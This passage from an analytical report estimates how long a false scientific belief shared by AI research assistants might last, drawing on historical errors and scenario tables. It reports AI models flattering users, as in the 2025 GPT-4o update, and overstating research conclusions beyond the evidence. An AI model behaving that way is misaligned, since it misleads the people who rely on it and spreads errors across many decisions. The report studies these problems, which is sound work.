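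In the simulation, every team knows how good its current strategy is and adopts a change only if it is an improvement. Scientists who share a false belief lack this knowledge, as cardiologists did with the rhythm drugs. The simulation therefore helps explain how a field can get stuck with a mediocre method, as Zollman's model does for treatments, but it is little help in estimating how long a false belief will last.

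### Which historical errors an assistant could have shortened

Some errors show up in papers or their data, for example as a total that does not add up or a contradiction between two papers. An assistant that reads everything could find these quickly. But if a whole field makes the same wrong assumption, its papers may all agree, and only a new trial or measurement can reveal the mistake. Correcting most of the historical errors took some checking of existing papers and some new evidence.

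| Error | What an assistant might have found in published work | What still needed new work | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase is unproven | Trials that together showed a benefit | Perhaps one large trial | Several years |
| Babies should sleep on their front | Two small studies pointing to harm by 1972 | Larger studies | Possibly years |
| Willpower runs down markedly with use | Too many significant results for such small samples | Joint replications | A few years |
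| Crystals must repeat | Mackay's work on non-repeating patterns | X-ray tests on large grains | Up to two years |
| Acid and stress cause ulcers | Palmer's use of the wrong stain | Growing the bacterium, treatment trials | Uncertain |
| People should limit cholesterol in food | Early evidence that it matters little | None | Uncertain |
| Rhythm drugs save lives | No large trial had counted deaths | CAST | Little |
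| Babies at risk should avoid peanuts | No trial had tested the advice | LEAP | Little |
| A few known genes drive depression | Samples too small for plausible effects | Data from hundreds of thousands of people | Little |
| Light travels at 299,776 km/s | Results that agreed too closely | New measurements | Little |
| Continents do not move | Matching rocks and fossils | Sea-floor surveys | Little |
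| Small studies are good enough | Low statistical power | Large replication projects | Little |

The last row suggests that detecting an error may not be enough to correct it. Cohen's 1962 paper on low statistical power changed little. An assistant could have repeated his calculation for every new study, but universities would still have rewarded people for publishing many small ones. Officials also set a limit on cholesterol in food after there was already evidence against the limit.

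Streptokinase is the strongest case for AI speeding correction, because much of the delay came from nobody pooling the trial results. A systematic review in medicine, which finds and assesses all the studies of a question, typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an AI system identified 96.7% of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for the usual pair of human reviewers. It also extracted data more accurately (93.1% against 79.7%). These are its developers' own figures, but even a less accurate system could keep a pooled result up to date as new trials appear.

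In 1972 there was little evidence on front sleeping to pool, and an assistant might have helped more by analyzing the unpublished data. Coding agents can now run, with little help, the kind of analysis that British researchers took about ten years to publish. But the researchers would have had to ask for it, and in the late 1970s few thought sleeping position mattered.

The effect would also have depended on how doctors used the assistant. A model trained on the textbooks of 1980 and asked whether to give streptokinase would probably have repeated the standard view that its benefit was unproven. If a doctor had instead told the same model to find every trial and pool the data on deaths, it might have found that the drug saved lives.

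## Estimating how long a bias shared by AI assistants would last

AI research assistants are too new for anyone to have watched them share a false belief for decades, so the historical cases are the main guide to how long one might last. Published arguments contain few numbers. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) says that replication, criticism and retraction correct human science over "months to decades", while an AI system could generate and judge thousands of hypotheses before any correction arrived. The estimate below is new and rough. It combines the dates of the historical cases with several guesses, and no published study has checked it.

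### Five steps to a correction

Before a shared error is corrected, someone has to notice evidence against the belief, someone has to test it, and specialists have to accept the result. Then an official body changes its guidance, or a developer changes its model, and people change what they do. The 14 historical cases give a range of durations for each step.

| Step | Range in the cases (years) | Middle value | Could AI shorten it? |
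|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0 to more than 80 | 10 | Yes, if papers or data already contain the evidence |
| Testing | 3 to 53 | 7 | Only the pooling of existing results |
| Accepting | 0 to about 10, together with guidance | 1 | It could go either way |
| Changing guidance or the model | See above | 1 | Yes for models, less for guidance |
| Changing use | 0 to about 12 | 1 | Yes, for people who rely on assistants |

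The noticing step runs from the year a belief became standard to the first good evidence against it. The earlier median of ten years excludes this step, even though people act on the error throughout it. The cases have no separate date for acceptance, so the even split between acceptance and guidance is a guess. The middle values add up to 20 years, but the median case took about 30 years from adoption to changed practice because many cases were very slow at one step.

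AI might speed up the design and analysis of a trial, but it cannot shorten the time the outcome takes to appear. The peanut trial, for example, had to follow babies until they were five.

Acceptance is harder to predict. An assistant that had read every trial could show a doubtful doctor the whole record in minutes. But assistants also tend to hide disagreement. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven AI systems write research reports. For each main conclusion, AI agents searched the cited documents for evidence on both sides, and a judge scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. For every system, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the documents justified. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93%. Language models did much of the scoring, so the exact percentages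 are uncertain. Still, early evidence against an accepted belief is usually mixed or limited, and such reports leave out those qualifications.

### Three scenarios

| Step | Historical middle | Existing data can settle it | It needs a new trial | No feasible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | 2 | 8 | – |
| Testing | 7 | 1 | 6 | – |
| Accepting | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Changing guidance or the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
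| Changing use | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total (years) | 20 | 6 | 17 | 38 or more |

Streptokinase is the model for questions that existing data can settle, because the trials had already been run. A second team could check an assistant's pooled result within a year. The two-year estimate for noticing the bias assumes that somebody asks for the pooled result. If nobody does, noticing takes ten years, as before, and the total rises to 14 years.

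**Correcting the bias needs a new trial.** This case is modelled on the advice on peanuts. An assistant could have pointed out that a trial was missing, but researchers would still have had to collect the evidence, so AI saves little time, perhaps two years in noticing the problem and one in testing. Correction would take longer if outcomes were slower to appear. The low-fat trial in women took 13 years from its first enrolments to publication, and a test that long would bring the bias's total duration to 24 years.

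When no feasible test exists, the estimate of 38 years comes from the limit on cholesterol in food. That is one case, and the dispute over saturated fat has already lasted longer. An assistant might shorten an error by explaining how weak the evidence is, or prolong it by repeating the official advice so consistently that fewer people question it. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so there is no good reason to estimate less than 38 years.

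### When reviewers use the authors' model

The scenarios assume that reviewers notice errors about as readily as they did in the past. Suppose instead that a share f of reviews come from the model that the authors used, and that this model misses the authors' error a share s of the time because it makes the same mistake. If reviews are the only way to catch the error, then

time to notice or accept = usual time / (1 − f × s)

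Nobody has measured s for a shared scientific belief. The table below uses a guess of 0.9.

| Share of reviews from the authors' model | Existing data can settle it | It needs a new trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 17 years |
| 21% | 7 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 24 years |
| 90% | 19 years | 55 years |

The 21% comes from *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), which cites the share of reviews flagged as AI-generated at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Nobody knows how many of those reviewers used the same model as the authors, so the present effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. At 90%, AI saves almost no time on errors that existing data can correct, and an error that needs a new trial lasts nearly three times as long as the historical median. The 90% row is probably too pessimistic, because people also discover errors outside peer review,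 as the radar engineers did.

Chauhan estimates that an automated research system favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when it searches the literature, 1.3 when it writes a summary and 1.2 when it judges the result, which might compound to a factor of about 2.18. If contrary evidence arrived at a steady rate and 2.18 times as much had to accumulate before anyone noticed it, noticing it would take 2.18 times as long. Chauhan chose the three factors by loose analogy with other studies and calls them first-order estimates, so they indicate the direction of the effect more than its size.

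Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, gives the general argument behind these calculations, which is that science corrects itself because the people who check results are largely independent of those who produce them. If the same models do both jobs, Jeannot argues, a second AI study offers "the form of verification without its substance". Flawed results also enter the training data of the next models, which then treat them as established. This argument is convincing for a model that checks its own work, but too strong for AI checking in general. Models from different companies often, but not always, make the same mistake, and AI reviewers have found planted errors that most human reviewers missed.

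### Updating a model and updating a profession

Members of a profession change their minds one at a time, as nurses did about infant sleeping position, whereas a company can simultaneously change every copy of a model that it runs on its own computers.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and by the next day the update had reached everyone. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

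The company's tests had missed the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway. The company thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause.

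OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because users could see it and the company had an earlier version to go back to. When a whole field shares a false belief, users can't see the fault and there is no earlier version without it. If an assistant had recommended heart rhythm drugs to doctors in 1985, few would have complained, because most of them already agreed.

OpenAI also removed only the increase in flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 54 models from eight companies 60 standard messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. OpenAI's published principles discourage this behaviour, yet it has persisted through several generations of models.

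A lasting bias does not always do harm. In the same study, 1,500 people made decisions with or without a chatbot. Those who used it moved away from their initial leaning on average, and their answers were slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so the chatbot's information had more effect than its flattery. But the participants leaned in both directions, so the experiment did not test a field where nearly everyone holds the same false belief. In such a field, an assistant that favours each user's leaning would favour that belief almost every time.

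Other measurements across generations point in different directions:

- Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini models. Sycophancy rose sharply in the second and returned to its earlier level in the third. A Gemini model did the scoring, and Keough and three relatives were among the five people who checked it, so this is weak evidence.
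- *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports that stereotypes in invented characters mostly declined from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.
- *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that newer models overgeneralised scientific findings more than older ones, except for Anthropic's Claude models.
- Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, found racial and gender stereotypes in 36,000 patient descriptions written by two newer models. Other researchers had earlier found such stereotypes in GPT-4.
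- *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) found the opposite trend. New major versions scored lower than their predecessors on 26 of 30 bias comparisons, while minor releases showed no pattern.

One reason for these differences may be the stage of training at which a bias enters. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour with smaller sets of examples and ratings. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models 4,442 questions with many acceptable answers, such as naming a random popular butterfly. One small model answered "Monarch" in all 30 attempts, and in 93% of 30 reworded versions of the question. Among the model's most persistent preferences, 62% matched the answer it gave after pretraining alone, compared with 21% of those most dependent on wording. Further training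 reduced the persistent biases by 4.5 percentage points and the others by 10.3, but persistent biases were also rarer to begin with. If the points are shares of all the questions, each kind fell by about two-fifths.

The butterfly evidence may not apply to medicine, and the work on origins covers only one model. That work does suggest why OpenAI could remove the extra flattery so quickly, since late adjustments had caused it and the previous version lacked them. A false belief that runs through the scientific literature would enter during pretraining, and every company's next model would learn it from much the same papers. Hu adds that AI models are largely outside the system of corrections and retraction notices.

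### Total exposure

How long an error lasts is only part of the damage. The number of decisions it touches is

total exposure = decisions per year × share affected × years

Suppose that specialists make a million decisions a year on some question, and that a false belief affects half of them.

| | Decisions per year | Share affected | Years | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 1 million | 50% | 20 | 10 million |
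| With assistants, same number of decisions | 1 million | 50% | 6 | 3 million |
| With assistants, five times as many decisions | 5 million | 50% | 6 | 15 million |

If a belief is corrected in six years instead of 20, total exposure still grows if assistants carry it into more than 3.3 times as many decisions a year. If the belief affects a smaller share of those decisions, assistants have to influence more of them for exposure to grow. At 22%, the lowest rate of overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found, exposure over the six years would pass ten million once assistants influenced about 7.6 million decisions a year.

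The GPT-4o episode shows how much scale can matter. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. If each of them sought advice on one decision a week, five days would cover about 360 million decisions. American doctors wrote about 1.4 million prescriptions for encainide and flecainide in 1987 and 1988 together. Comparing harm would require multiplying each count by the average damage per decision, because most flattery does little damage, while the drugs killed patients. By February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so the same five days would have covered almost twice as many decisions.

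The formula also assumes constant exposure from the first day, which fits a hosted model better than a profession. Hu argues that errors used to be contained because they spread slowly, as reviews took time to compile and textbooks changed gradually. The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts took years to reach most parents, while OpenAI's update reached all its users in two days.

### How far to trust fourteen cases

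The historical figures would be very uncertain even if the cases were a random sample. On that assumption, the median time from evidence to practice for all errors of this kind should lie between 6 and 17 years, with about 94% confidence. Those are the fourth and eleventh values when the cases are ordered by this time. But the cases are famous errors that somebody eventually corrected, so the true range is wider and probably extends further upwards.

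The steps may also depend on one another. An error that is hard to notice is often hard to test, and when it is both, adding up the middle values for each step understates how long the error lasts.

Jeannot's argument about independence is a stronger reason for doubt, because it would apply even if there were a thousand cases with exact dates. If geologists everywhere, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa, had relied on an assistant trained mostly on American textbooks, the historical dates would be of little use for estimating how long the belief in fixed continents would have lasted.
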